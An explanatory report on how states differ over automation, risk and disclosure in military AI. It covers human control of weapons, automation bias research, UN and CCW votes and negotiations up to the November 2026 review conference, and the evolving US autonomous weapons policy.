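# How states differ over automation, risk and transparency in military AI, and how this divides international policy

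## What do states disagree about when they discuss military AI?

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for tasks that once required human judgment, such as sorting intelligence, planning supplies, proposing targets and, in some weapons, choosing what to hit. Governments have discussed it formally for more than a decade, and for most of that time they focused on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once a person has activated them. The discussions have since widened, partly because armies began using AI in combat in roles where a person still gives the order. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes a prominent American example, the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sensors and helps staff identify targets. Using it, twenty people in one US Army corps matched the performance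 of a targeting cell of more than two thousand during the Iraq war. US commanders reportedly also relied on it in the 2026 war against Iran, when information that used to take hours or days to reach them arrived in minutes.

States disagree about how much of warfare they may automate, which risks matter most, and what they must disclose and answer for. A state can be strict on one of these questions and lax on another. For example, it might insist on a human decision for every strike but refuse to tell anyone how its systems work.

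### Automation, danger and disclosure

States agree on a basic principle for automation, but they agree less on what it requires in practice. In 2019, the main UN expert group on autonomous weapons accepted that people must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) points out that some people want control over the machine itself, while others only want the machine to carry out what a human intended. Many governments ask for "meaningful human control", meaning that people understand, limit and can stop a weapon's use of force. The United States prefers "appropriate" human judgment, a looser standard that lets the human role vary with the system and the situation.

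In 2025 most states in the expert group welcomed a compromise phrase, "context-appropriate human control and judgment", but Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, found that they disagreed about its legal meaning. Austria and Pakistan held that existing law already implies such control. The United States held that it is useful guidance for obeying the law but not itself a legal requirement. Using a weapon without that control is therefore already illegal on the Austrian reading, but legal on the American one as long as the attack meets the other rules.

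The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025) contains the Secretary-General's summary of what governments had written to him about the technology. They worried about shorter decision times, loss of human control, excessive trust in software, accidental escalation, an arms race, and a widening gap between states that have the technology and states that don't. Several also raised concerns about AI in nuclear command and control, meaning the people, procedures and systems through which leaders order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. Governments listed benefits too, including greater precision, fewer errors and a clearer picture of where civilians are, and speed was cited as both a benefit and a danger. The summary mostly does not name the states that raised each concern, so it shows the range of fears but not how governments rank them. That ranking matters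 for policy because a government that mainly fears accidents has reason to want testing and limits, while one that mainly fears a faster rival may see those limits as dangerous.

Disclosure means a government telling other states or the public what military AI it has, what rules it follows and how it tests its systems. Diplomats use the term "confidence-building measures" for voluntary steps such as sharing policies or giving notice of tests. Disclosure has little to do with explainability, which is whether anyone can work out why a system produced a given output. For example, a government could publish its whole policy for a system whose outputs nobody can explain.

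Both problems make it harder to hold anyone accountable. After a wrongful strike, the state may not release the records investigators need, and they may be unable to explain what the software did. Even with the records and an explanation, they may find that many people share the fault. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) describe a "many hands problem" in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, in which a system's behaviour reflects choices by many people, from its designers to its users.

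### Who decides in a strike

Military manuals divide targeting in different ways, but a single strike has roughly five steps. A person or machine detects an object, identifies it, decides whether to attack, strikes, and then assesses the damage. Suppose the object is a truck that may be carrying rockets.

| Kind of system | Detects and identifies the truck | Decides to attack | Strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
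| Decision-support system | Software flags it; a person interprets the result | A person | A person, using a separate weapon |
| Weapon that needs approval for each strike | The weapon | A person, who must say yes | The weapon |
| Supervised weapon | The weapon | The weapon, unless a person stops it in time | The weapon |
| Unsupervised autonomous weapon | The weapon | The weapon, within limits that a person set beforehand | The weapon |

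Software can help with the assessment afterwards in all four cases. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (Creutz, 2026) gives the usual shorthand for the human role. A person who must approve each use of lethal force is "in the loop", a person who watches and can intervene is "on the loop", and a person who cannot intervene after activation is "out of the loop". A supervised weapon counts as autonomous under the definition above because it will fire if the supervisor does nothing.

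In the last row of the table, people make their decisions earlier, when someone chooses the area, the duration and the "target profile", a general description such as a vehicle's shape or heat signature. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, stresses in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that whoever activates the weapon therefore cannot know in advance exactly what it will hit, or when, or where. Landmines work this way, as do the rapid-fire guns that defend ships against missiles, and neither needs AI. Most such weapons today attack missiles, radars or warships in places without civilians, and almost all have a human supervisor. States therefore disagree about how far to extend this existing practice to moving weapons, crowded places and human targets.

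The rows also overlap, because a change of setting can move the same system from one category to another. Blanchard and Bruun cite the American Patriot air-defence system, which has a manual mode, in which the operator fires, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages the target itself. A rule that sorted equipment into autonomous and non-autonomous would miss this, and they suggest looking instead at how tasks pass between person and machine in each use.

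### Why approval may not mean control

A person who must approve a system's actions may still have very little control over it. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) write in *Beyond Killer Robots* that meaningful control requires a person to understand what the system is doing, follow it in real time, be able to step in, and be answerable for the outcome. The ICRC asks that a supervisor on the loop have awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene and some means of doing so, such as a communication link. An enemy can jam that link, and speed reduces the time available to intervene.

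Speed is also a main reason armies want the software. Faster recommendations lead to more attacks in quick succession, some of them before better information about the target comes in. Blanchard and Bruun warn that, at worst, a decision-support system becomes an autonomous weapon in practice, with an operator who passively approves what it recommends. They point to Habsora ("the Gospel"), which Israel used in Gaza to recommend targets. A person formally authorises each strike, but the system is reportedly meant to keep the delay between recommendation and attack so short that, without careful safeguards, the decision could become effectively automatic.

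The psychological part of this is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated systems. It produces errors of omission, when someone fails to act because no alert came, and errors of commission, when someone follows bad advice. Better software does not eliminate the bias, and earlier research that Kahn and colleagues review found more of these errors when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

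Kahn and colleagues measured how often people switch to a wrong answer on an AI's advice. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from its wings and tail. They then usually got advice, which they believed came from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where they could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9%. Those figures include trials in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% and 18%.

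That is encouraging for armies that train their people, but students filling in a twelve-minute survey face very different conditions from a targeting cell in a war. The study also could not test errors of omission and did not isolate training as the cause. Evidence on time pressure comes from civilian work. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, an experiment with pathologists (2026), participants relied significantly more on AI suggestions when they had to hurry, even though the rate of plain automation bias was only about 7%.

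People also fail to take correct advice from machines. Both groups in the West Point study did so in about 45% of trials, though this figure includes both distrust of the AI and confidence in a first answer. Distrust can lead to deaths. The American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

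Orders can also reduce human control, even when no one is biased. According to early reports about Lavender, an Israeli system for finding suspected fighters, operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably incorrect, and that the system's use reflected the levels of confidence that commanders would accept. If so, the key decision was where to set the threshold, and an inspector who watched only the operator would miss it.

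### The law that already applies

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies whatever the technology. The principle of distinction requires attackers to target only fighters and military objects, never civilians. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. Precaution requires attackers to take feasible steps to verify the target and spare civilians. The ICRC argues that all three depend on human judgment about particular circumstances, so a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon must be sure beforehand that every strike it could make would be lawful. This gets harder the longer the weapon operates and the busier the area, since a truck that was carrying rockets may have unloaded them and picked up refugees. Some governments answer that machines can follow these rules better than people do.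 Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires states party to the protocol to carry out a weapons review, their own legal check of a new weapon. This duty clearly covers autonomous weapons, but it is unsettled whether it also covers software that only advises.

### Where states argue

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a treaty that restricts weapons that cause needless suffering or strike indiscriminately. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, lists 128 parties, which make decisions by consensus. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026) defines consensus as the absence of formal objection, so a state can join one while disliking parts of the text, and any single state can block one. The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts has worked on autonomous weapons since 2017. Its most recent mandate,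 for 2024 to 2026, is to draft elements of an "instrument", and it leaves open whether that instrument would be binding. A binding result could take the form of a new protocol, which would bind only the parties that accept it. By March 2025, 111 of the 128 parties had accepted the protocol that bans blinding lasers.

The First Committee of the UN General Assembly deals with disarmament and is open to every UN member. It often decides by vote, as it did on 49 of the 63 drafts it adopted in 2025. No single state can block a resolution, but resolutions are only recommendations. The General Assembly can also adopt texts that were blocked elsewhere. After Iran, North Korea and Syria prevented consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, its supporters took it to the Assembly, which adopted it by vote. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, and a majority cannot make a reluctant military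 power join. Mexico has complained that consensus works as a "veto power". Defenders of consensus reply that security agreements need the consent of the states that must carry them out. Ebo and Prizeman see merit in both views, and suggest that states might require consensus for measures they must implement at home and a lower threshold for political declarations.

The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which took place in 2023, 2024 and 2026. The summits are not universal, and they produce non-binding documents that each government can choose to endorse. The American-led Political Declaration on military AI, from 2023, works similarly and had nearly 60 endorsements by October 2024. UNIDIR (2025), the UN's disarmament research institute, credits both with broadening the debate from autonomous weapons to other military uses of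 AI.

### What counts as a state's attitude

A national "attitude" to military AI can mean what a government says, how it votes, what its forces build and use, or what its public thinks. These often differ. China says it favours a binding treaty on autonomous weapons when "conditions are mature", yet it abstained on the General Assembly's 2024 resolution. Creutz compares China's statements with two pieces of its hardware: a robot dog carrying a machine gun, which China presented in 2024, and Jiutian, a large drone built to release swarms of smaller ones, which first flew successfully in December 2025. They show heavy investment in the area that China's diplomats propose to regulate, but neither proves that China fields weapons that choose their own targets, since a person could fire the robot's gun by remote control.

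A state's vote can also change when its government does. The United States supported the General Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024 and opposed the next one in 2025. Bruun and colleagues attribute this partly to the change of administration. Jungherr and colleagues surveyed public opinion in nine countries, including China and the United States, in January 2026. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular military use of AI in every country.

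Practice is the hardest of the four to observe. According to Creutz, it is still unclear whether a fully autonomous weapon has ever killed anyone in battle, and the states and companies that develop such weapons seem unwilling to say whether the suspected cases count.

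## How have states voted and negotiated since 2023?

The UN publishes how each state voted, so votes are easier to observe than weapons. The First Committee has voted on a resolution about autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023. The same governments then vote on each resolution again in the full General Assembly.

### Votes on autonomous weapons

| First Committee vote | In favour | Against | Abstaining | United States | Russia | China | India | Israel |
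|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Yes | No | Abstained | No | Abstained |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Yes | No | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | No | No | Abstained | Yes | No |
| 2026 | 163 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |

For 2026, the table gives only the votes in favour. The figure comes from the headline *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, published by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty.

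Attendance explains much of the apparent fall in support until 2025 and the recovery that followed. In both 2023 and 2024, 177 states voted, compared with 169 in the committee in 2025. When the full Assembly took up the 2025 resolution that December, 177 states voted again. The result was 164 to 6 with 7 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Both the number of states voting and the number of yes votes were eight higher than in the committee.

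Between 2023 and 2025, the list of opponents changed more than the vote totals did. The United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* lists the 2023 opponents as Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia. The committee's official 2025 roll call, published by the United Nations, lists Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. India had switched from no to yes, and the United States from yes to no. India's opposition in 2023 was unusually broad, as it cast the only vote against a paragraph affirming that international law, including the UN Charter, humanitarian law and human rights law, applies to autonomous weapons. The tally does not show which of these India objected to.

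Military allies also split in the 2025 roll-call vote. Among NATO members, Britain, France and Germany voted yes, Poland and Türkiye abstained, and the United States voted no. Japan and South Korea, which also depend on American protection, voted yes. Ukraine did not vote.

Some states supported the 2025 resolution with reservations. The committee voted separately on parts of the text, and India, Japan, Latvia, Lithuania, Romania and South Korea abstained on one operative paragraph before voting for the whole resolution. That paragraph passed by 135 to 5, with 13 abstentions.

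### What a yes vote commits a state to

States can vote for these resolutions without supporting a treaty. In 2023 the main request was for the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and report on them. The United States supported that request but said it would not back a parallel process that weakened the expert group in Geneva, so it could vote in favour and still oppose negotiations anywhere else.

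The 2024 resolution went further by setting up talks in New York open to all states. Stop Killer Robots welcomed this as a first in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), and delegates from 96 states attended the talks in May 2025. The next resolution was more cautious, but the United States still voted against it. Its sponsors, led by Austria, encouraged "further exchanges" without setting a date or format, and called on CCW parties to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". In *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), Stop Killer Robots called it "extremely disappointing" that the text did not reflect the majority's wish to start negotiating urgently.

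Support shrinks as proposals become more specific. In September 2025, 42 states told the expert group in a joint statement that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of its working draft. By November 2026, around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules within a short time, according to *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. That is a majority of the world's states, but about sixty fewer than vote for the annual resolution. Support has grown since September 2025 if the figures of 42 and 100 are comparable, though signing a joint statement takes more commitment than favouring a position.

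### Military AI in general, and nuclear weapons

The First Committee also votes on military AI beyond autonomous weapons. The United States voted for the first resolution on the subject in 2024 and against its successor in November 2025. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* gives the 2025 committee result as 166 to 5, with 5 abstentions, while Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* lists it as 163 to 5, with 5 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted the text in December by 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions.

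The five opponents in December were Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. China neither opposed the resolution nor abstained, despite its caution about the autonomous weapons resolutions. The resolution was modest, as its main practical step was to arrange informal exchanges between states in Geneva.

The vote on AI in nuclear command and control divided states differently. A new resolution demanded continued human control over these systems. The committee approved it by 115 to 8 and the Assembly adopted it by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions each time. Britain and France, which had supported the resolution on autonomous weapons, voted no alongside Russia and the United States. Of the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, only China did not vote against the resolution. The other opponents in the Assembly were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African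 Republic, Israel and North Korea.

These results make it hard to divide states into supporters and opponents of regulation. Britain and France accept a UN process on autonomous weapons but resist the one on nuclear systems. Russia, Israel, North Korea and the United States opposed all three resolutions in December 2025, but for partly different reasons.

### Endorsements at the REAIM summits

The voluntary REAIM documents commit governments to less than a treaty would. More than 50 countries endorsed the first at the 2023 summit in The Hague, and more than 60 endorsed the second at the 2024 summit in Seoul. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the document, and some others joined later.

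| Summit | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Over 50 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, 2024 | Over 60 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 35 at the summit, more later | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

Delegates in A Coruña gave two main reasons for holding back. One was the strained relationship between the United States and its European allies, which made some governments reluctant to sign joint statements until they saw how it would develop. The other was competition, which the Dutch defence minister described as a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to limit themselves while their adversaries carry on.

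The competition argument is a little odd for a voluntary document, which no court can enforce and a government could later ignore. It makes more sense if governments expect their own officials, parliaments or allies to hold them to what they sign. The American explanation is hard to reconcile with the UN votes three months earlier, when Britain, Japan and South Korea supported a resolution that Washington opposed. Allies may be willing to differ with Washington in a routine annual vote but hesitate to launch something new without it.

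The drop also somewhat exaggerates the loss of support. The 2026 figure is a count taken at the summit, and the three documents had different contents, so a government could have supported one but not another. But the forum clearly lost the support of both leading military powers, even though it was designed to be easy for them to join.

### The expert report of September 2026

The CCW's expert group held the last meeting of its mandate from 31 August to 4 September 2026 and reached agreement the next day. Nearly 130 countries accepted a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report carried by Geo News, presents the agreement as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

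*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) is much more critical of the report, calling it "heavily watered-down" and saying that the United States and Russia weakened it. Magnus Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, so his judgements come from one side of the argument.

Both descriptions can be right. States had argued for years about what counts as an autonomous weapon, and they can't write a rule without settling which weapons it covers. But a definition doesn't determine what states may do with those weapons. A government that wants no new rules can therefore accept a definition while conceding little, particularly when the decision about negotiations is still to come.

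### The conference of November 2026

That decision fell to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. The parties hold review conferences about every five years and use them to decide whether the convention needs new protocols. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, had hoped for a binding agreement in 2026, his last year in office. In a video message, he urged delegates to move towards negotiating one with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*).

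Before the meeting, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that states launch negotiations. A clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. The United States proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

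On Monday Russia blocked the conference's agenda in a dispute over observers, who attend CCW meetings without being parties to the convention. On Tuesday Pakistan told delegates that their decision would determine the convention's credibility. By Friday they were drafting in private. Løvold gives the fullest account of how the central sentence changed.

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
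| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | A "protocol"; then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and a "presumption of a protocol"; then an instrument with binding and non-binding "elements" |
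| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

On Thursday delegates also argued about the purpose of a protocol. Under one draft, it would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary". This was a large concession to states that think existing law is sufficient. A protocol that restates the law might still be useful, because governments disagree about what the law requires, but it might not prohibit any weapon that is now legal.

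Friday's "framework protocol" confused people because the CCW is already a framework, a short general treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons. Løvold writes that nobody seemed to know how another framework would fit under it. The phrase soon disappeared. Over the following hours, the states that wanted a treaty gave up one guarantee after another that the result would be binding, hoping to win the support of Russia and the United States.

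By two in the morning they had dropped the demand that the result be binding. Russia still refused, reportedly because of the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow that would allow any negotiations. Delegates suspected that Russia was citing constraints at home as a tactic to win concessions. Outsiders can't easily tell whether they were right. Russia evidently objected to more than binding rules, since the text no longer promised any.

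Both phrases were gone by the time the talks ended. States will "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. It could still become a binding protocol, but that would require a further decision by consensus.

### How much the changed words matter

Agreeing to "elaborate" a text can still lead to a treaty, although the word sounds weaker than "negotiate" and Russia evidently thought the difference important enough to argue over for a night. In 2019, on Russia's initiative, the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the treaty in 2024. But that committee knew it was writing a convention. In Geneva states agreed only on an "instrument", which could be a treaty, a declaration or a set of guidelines.

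The loss of "prohibitions and restrictions" affects the content more directly. Those words summarised the two-tier approach that most supporters of a treaty want, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons outright and restrict the rest. They also closely resemble the convention's title, which begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons", so they seem to belong in a CCW mandate. States can still propose prohibitions over the next two years, but a government that opposes them can now answer that the mandate does not mention them.

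The majority did better on timing. It got the two-year deadline from the plan it had backed at the start of the week, rather than the five years the United States had wanted. The opponents of binding rules kept the legal status open and the consensus rule in place.

### Who blocked what

The reports agree that Russia and the United States weakened the outcome, but they divide the blame differently. Løvold's headline names both countries, but his account of the last hours describes only Russian objections. The Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post opens by attributing the weaker result to Russia, then lists the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules. The accounts fit together best if all three opposed a commitment to a treaty and Russia kept objecting after the text no longer contained one.

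The positions of Britain, France, Germany and China are less clear. Neither account names them as blocking the final text, but they may not support a binding protocol, since a state that dislikes a proposal has no need to object in public if Russia is already doing so. The three European states voted for the 2025 resolution, which refers to "future negotiations", and China abstained. But a vote on a recommendation doesn't settle whether a government would accept a protocol with specific prohibitions.

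### Progress or failure

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, contrasts her view with that of campaigners, who saw mostly delay. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, said that states had agreed only to a fourteenth year of talks while the weapons were already enabling atrocities. Deen used the phrase "dead end".

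A diplomat told Reuters that military powers had put many obstacles in the way of a protocol but that it "remains a possibility", and the mandate is short.

The best argument for progress is the difference between the new mandate and the old one. The expert group's task from 2024 to 2026 was to draft elements of an instrument. States have now agreed to produce the instrument itself by a set date, starting from an agreed definition. Russia accepted this, although it told the First Committee in 2023 that it opposed any legally binding instrument on these weapons.

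The reason to expect failure is that the consensus rule has not changed, and it applies both to the text of the instrument and to its adoption as a protocol. Russia's objections to only two phrases changed a mandate that most delegations supported, and Russia will have the same power in 2028. A binding result would therefore require Russia and the United States to change their positions or decide that a protocol is too weak to be worth blocking. The new mandate gives them little reason to change their positions.

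### A treaty outside the CCW

Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules must now pursue them outside the CCW. They have two main options. They could adopt a treaty by vote in the General Assembly, as states did with the Arms Trade Treaty. Or a group of willing governments could negotiate a treaty themselves, as happened with the bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Both bans came after CCW talks had disappointed the governments involved.

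Either route would remove the veto. States could restore the prohibitions they gave up in November, and a General Assembly process would also include the more than sixty UN members that are not parties to the CCW. There looks to be enough support for some kind of treaty, if the roughly 100 countries that favour binding rules would join one. But Russia and the United States warned in 2023 against moving the subject out of the CCW, and there is little reason to expect them or Israel to take part.

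The main objection to the idea is therefore that the states most likely to build and use advanced autonomous weapons would remain free to do so. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is an extreme example, since none of its 74 parties as of October 2025 has nuclear weapons.

Supporters of a separate treaty reply that a ban can change how states regard a weapon, including states that never sign. The mine ban provides some evidence. In 2025 only Russia voted against the General Assembly's annual resolution supporting it, and China voted in favour without being a party, though it gave up nothing by doing so. The same pressure may not work on autonomous weapons, because investigators can find and photograph a mine, but whether a drone chose its own target may depend on a software setting that leaves no visible trace.

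The mine ban has also become less secure as the threat of war has grown. Its annual resolution won 161 votes in the First Committee in 2023 and 154 in 2025, while abstentions rose from 16 to 23. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, abstained in 2025. The UN's summary of that year's Assembly votes mentions reports that several countries intended to leave the treaty. Members of an autonomous weapons treaty could face similar pressure if a neighbour outside the treaty began using such weapons against them.

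Some governments also distrust treaties negotiated outside the UN. Egypt supported the 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons and told the First Committee that an algorithm must not fully control decisions to kill. At the same meeting, it said it would abstain on the resolutions about the mine and cluster munition treaties, partly because states had developed both treaties outside the UN. This suggests that negotiating through the General Assembly would keep some supporters whom a self-selected group of states would lose.

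India's record on mines is the strongest argument for keeping talks on autonomous weapons in the CCW. India, a large military power, has not joined the mine ban treaty, but it accepted the CCW's weaker protocol on mines, which it said takes account of states' legitimate defence needs. Under that protocol it stopped producing mines that detectors cannot find, and it also observes a moratorium on exporting anti-personnel mines. CCW states have not yet agreed on even a limited rule for autonomous weapons, and their new mandate gives them until 2028 to do so.

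## How much military automation do the United States, China and Russia accept?

The United States, China and Russia all accept a great deal of military automation. Each says that people must remain responsible for the use of force, but none has agreed to an international rule that would stop it from fielding autonomous weapons. The United States relies on an internal approval process that does not rule out any weapon in advance. China supports a ban, but defines the weapons it would ban so narrowly that very few could qualify. Russia argues that existing law is enough and that each state should decide how to keep people in control.

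Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2023), in *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons*, compared what the three governments say with what they do. They studied each delegation's statements and working papers in the CCW's expert group, their own observations from the group's meetings, and each government's defence policies, investments and weapons. They looked at weapons as well as statements on the theory that armies create norms (shared ideas of what is appropriate in war) by repeating a practice, even if nobody has debated it. For example, if air-defence crews routinely get only a short time to veto an attack, that can come to look like a normal amount of human control.

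The researchers concluded that all three governments were sceptical of regulation, to different degrees and for different reasons, and wanted to remain free to develop their weapons. This conclusion is an interpretation of public sources. The researchers argue openly for new law, chose which weapons and statements to discuss, and could not watch Chinese, Russian or American operators in combat. Their account ends in early 2023, so it can be partly checked against later events.

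### The American approval process

The written American standard is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 (*DoDD 3000.09*, 2012). Ash Carter signed it as deputy secretary of defense, and the Pentagon amended it in 2017 and reissued it in 2023. Its central requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. One aim is to prevent "unintended engagements", or attacks on people or objects that nobody meant to hit.

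The Pentagon's 2023 text requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before the forces receive them. The policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the research chief at the first review and the acquisition chief at the second. They consider, among other things, whether the weapon works as intended, stays within limits of time and area, and resists enemy tampering. Some weapons are exempt from this process, including supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden missile attacks. The deputy secretary can also waive it if there is an urgent military need.

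This procedure is demanding on paper, but the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Michael Horowitz told reporters (Breaking Defense, 2023). Horowitz ran the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 revision and later co-wrote the West Point study of automation bias. He also said that the revision was "not a major policy change" and that the directive does not cover the science and technology phase. According to Breaking Defense, this phase includes laboratory work, early prototypes and field experiments, and even the most advanced autonomous weapon programmes were still in it. A project can therefore reach field experiments before the directive requires anyone to approve it.

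The directive also requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates these weapons to take appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and the rules of engagement, according to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), the Pentagon's own account of the revision. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon into a crowded street is therefore still responsible for that decision, even if the weapon was approved years earlier.

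It is hard to judge how strictly the reviewers apply the process. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2023 that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon (DefenseScoop, *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023), so outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers have ever rejected a weapon.

### What "appropriate" allows

American diplomats have defended the word "appropriate" because it is flexible. They wrote in a 2018 working paper, quoted by Bode and colleagues, that there is "not a fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" for every situation. They pointed to Phalanx and Aegis, which defend ships against air and missile attack, as models of how people and machines should work together. The argument is strong for such systems because a missile may arrive too quickly for a sailor to approve each shot, the target is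 clearly military, and there are few civilians in the open sea.

The US directive on autonomous weapons requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force, but it leaves the officials who review a weapon and the commander who uses it to decide what that means in a given case. Suppose a commander sends a drone to look for rocket launchers in a valley beyond the range of its radio link. The commander chooses the area, the time limit and the kind of vehicle to attack, and nobody can intervene after that. Those choices could count as appropriate judgment under the directive. Many supporters of "meaningful human control" would say that someone must also be able to call off the attack if a bus drives into the valley.

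The United States also argues on humanitarian grounds that autonomous functions can make attacks more accurate, spare civilians and carry out a commander's intentions more faithfully. Its delegates told the expert group that states should encourage such innovation and not try to "stigmatize or ban" it. The argument could be right about some weapons and wrong about others, so it is a reason to test each system rather than assume it has these benefits.

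The boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons may also depend on policy alone. Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that some American weapons are technically capable of full autonomy, but the military fields them as semi-autonomous because its policy requires an operator to choose the targets. A change of orders could then make such a weapon autonomous without any change to its hardware.

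### The 2026 rewrite

In 2026 the Trump administration set out to change these rules and speed up adoption. On 9 January the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, instructed the Pentagon to require AI vendors to accept any lawful military use of their models, a demand central to the department's later dispute with Anthropic. This removes one outside limit on automation, since vendors can no longer use their contracts to forbid uses that the law allows, and leaves only the law and the Pentagon's own policy as limits.

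On 5 June 2026, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and requires it to review the directive every year. The directive's 2023 rules may therefore no longer apply as written.

In the memorandum, Trump wrote that earlier administrations had slowed the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy" while competitors built autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". He presented faster adoption as a way to protect soldiers, keep an advantage over adversaries and make attacks precise enough to reduce harm to civilians.

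The memorandum also contains safeguards. AI systems must be reliable and controllable, and it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Commanders remain accountable for protecting civil liberties. But the phrase "human judgment" does not appear in the text. The instruction on Directive 3000.09 instead requires AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". This is a different requirement, because a system can respect the chain of command by doing exactly what a general authorised, even if no person looks at the individual targets.

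Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, objected to the timetable a week later. In a letter described in DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he asked Hegseth whether 90 days was enough time to analyse the risks. His case for caution was military and didn't depend on any view about whether machines should kill. He argued that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that a host country might respond by closing its bases or airspace to American forces. An enemy might even provoke such an incident by tampering with a hastily fielded weapon.

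Congress is also considering whether to put some of the standard into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the association notes has lacked a clear definition, and tries to make it more specific by requiring that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene or shut it down, and take manual control if it fails. It would also put the existing review process into statute, so that a president could not change it by memorandum.

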